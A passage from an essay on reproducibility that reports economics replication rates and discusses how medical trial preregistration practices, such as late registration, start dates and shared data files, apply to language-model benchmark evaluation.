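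The same project shows that a successful reproduction can miss coding errors and results that depend on how the data are analyzed. An earlier version, Brodeur, Mikola and Cook's *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reports coding errors in about 25% of the studies, excluding minor problems such as broken file paths. The teams also tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. When the teams changed how the outcome was measured, only 45% of 96 estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

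Replication with new data is harder still. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) measured replication success in 13 ways and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Critics of the 86% replication rate in the retracted paper also objected, among other things, to how it defined success.

### What carries over to model evaluation

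The main argument for publishing late-registered trials is that doctors can't ask several hundred patients to repeat one, and it is much weaker for language models. An evaluator can usually write new items, register a plan and run the model again within days, so readers can reasonably ask for that second run before they accept a claim as confirmatory. Medicine's compromise of publishing the result with a clear label makes more sense when a rerun is impossible or very expensive, for example because the provider has retired the model or the test involves long agent runs.

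An early registration date is also less reassuring for model evaluations than for medical trials, because outputs are easy to generate and evaluators can run a test privately before registering it. A trial takes months or years, and many people know when it started. If its researchers register before the first participant enrols, they can't yet have seen its results. A rule that copied medicine's wording, such as "register before the first official run", wouldn't prevent private runs, so evaluators also need safeguards such as Vaccaro's pilot history or a test on later models.

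Of medicine's reasons for late registration, correcting publication bias carries over best to benchmarks. If a developer runs ten benchmarks and reports only the six with good scores, readers will overestimate the model. Registering the other four late would correct that impression. Trial researchers also owe publication to the patients who accepted a risk, but evaluators have no such duty because a benchmark has no patients.

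Model evaluators don't have to register their studies, and a developer can publish scores on its own website without an editor's approval. A rule alone probably wouldn't be enough, since in medicine only about one in five published randomised trials were registered on time despite the ICMJE's policy. Evaluators who register voluntarily are probably more careful than average. If their results hold up better, that won't prove that registration was the cause, for the same reason that the Cochrane ratings don't. A missing registration is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, because most evaluators have never had to register anything.

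The findings on shared files are easier to apply. An outsider who gets the raw replies without the extraction rule and the list of exclusions is in much the same position as the analysts who had only original sources. Leaderboards and conferences could act as data editors by running the scoring code before they publish a score. This would catch missing files and wrong totals, but not a faulty extraction rule.

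Success rates from other sciences don't carry over directly to language-model evaluations. Averaging a column of grades is simpler than repeating a regression, so complete benchmark files should reproduce the published score more than 85% of the time. Rerunning a hosted model succeeds much less often, judging by the 18 software-engineering studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat.

Evaluators could also adopt the start-date field from trial registries and enter the date of the first model call, including calls in pilot runs. Holst and Carlisle's results are a reason to keep every version of that entry and not to rely on the author's word alone. For a hosted model, the provider's usage records could confirm when an account first called it, but they wouldn't show calls from other accounts.
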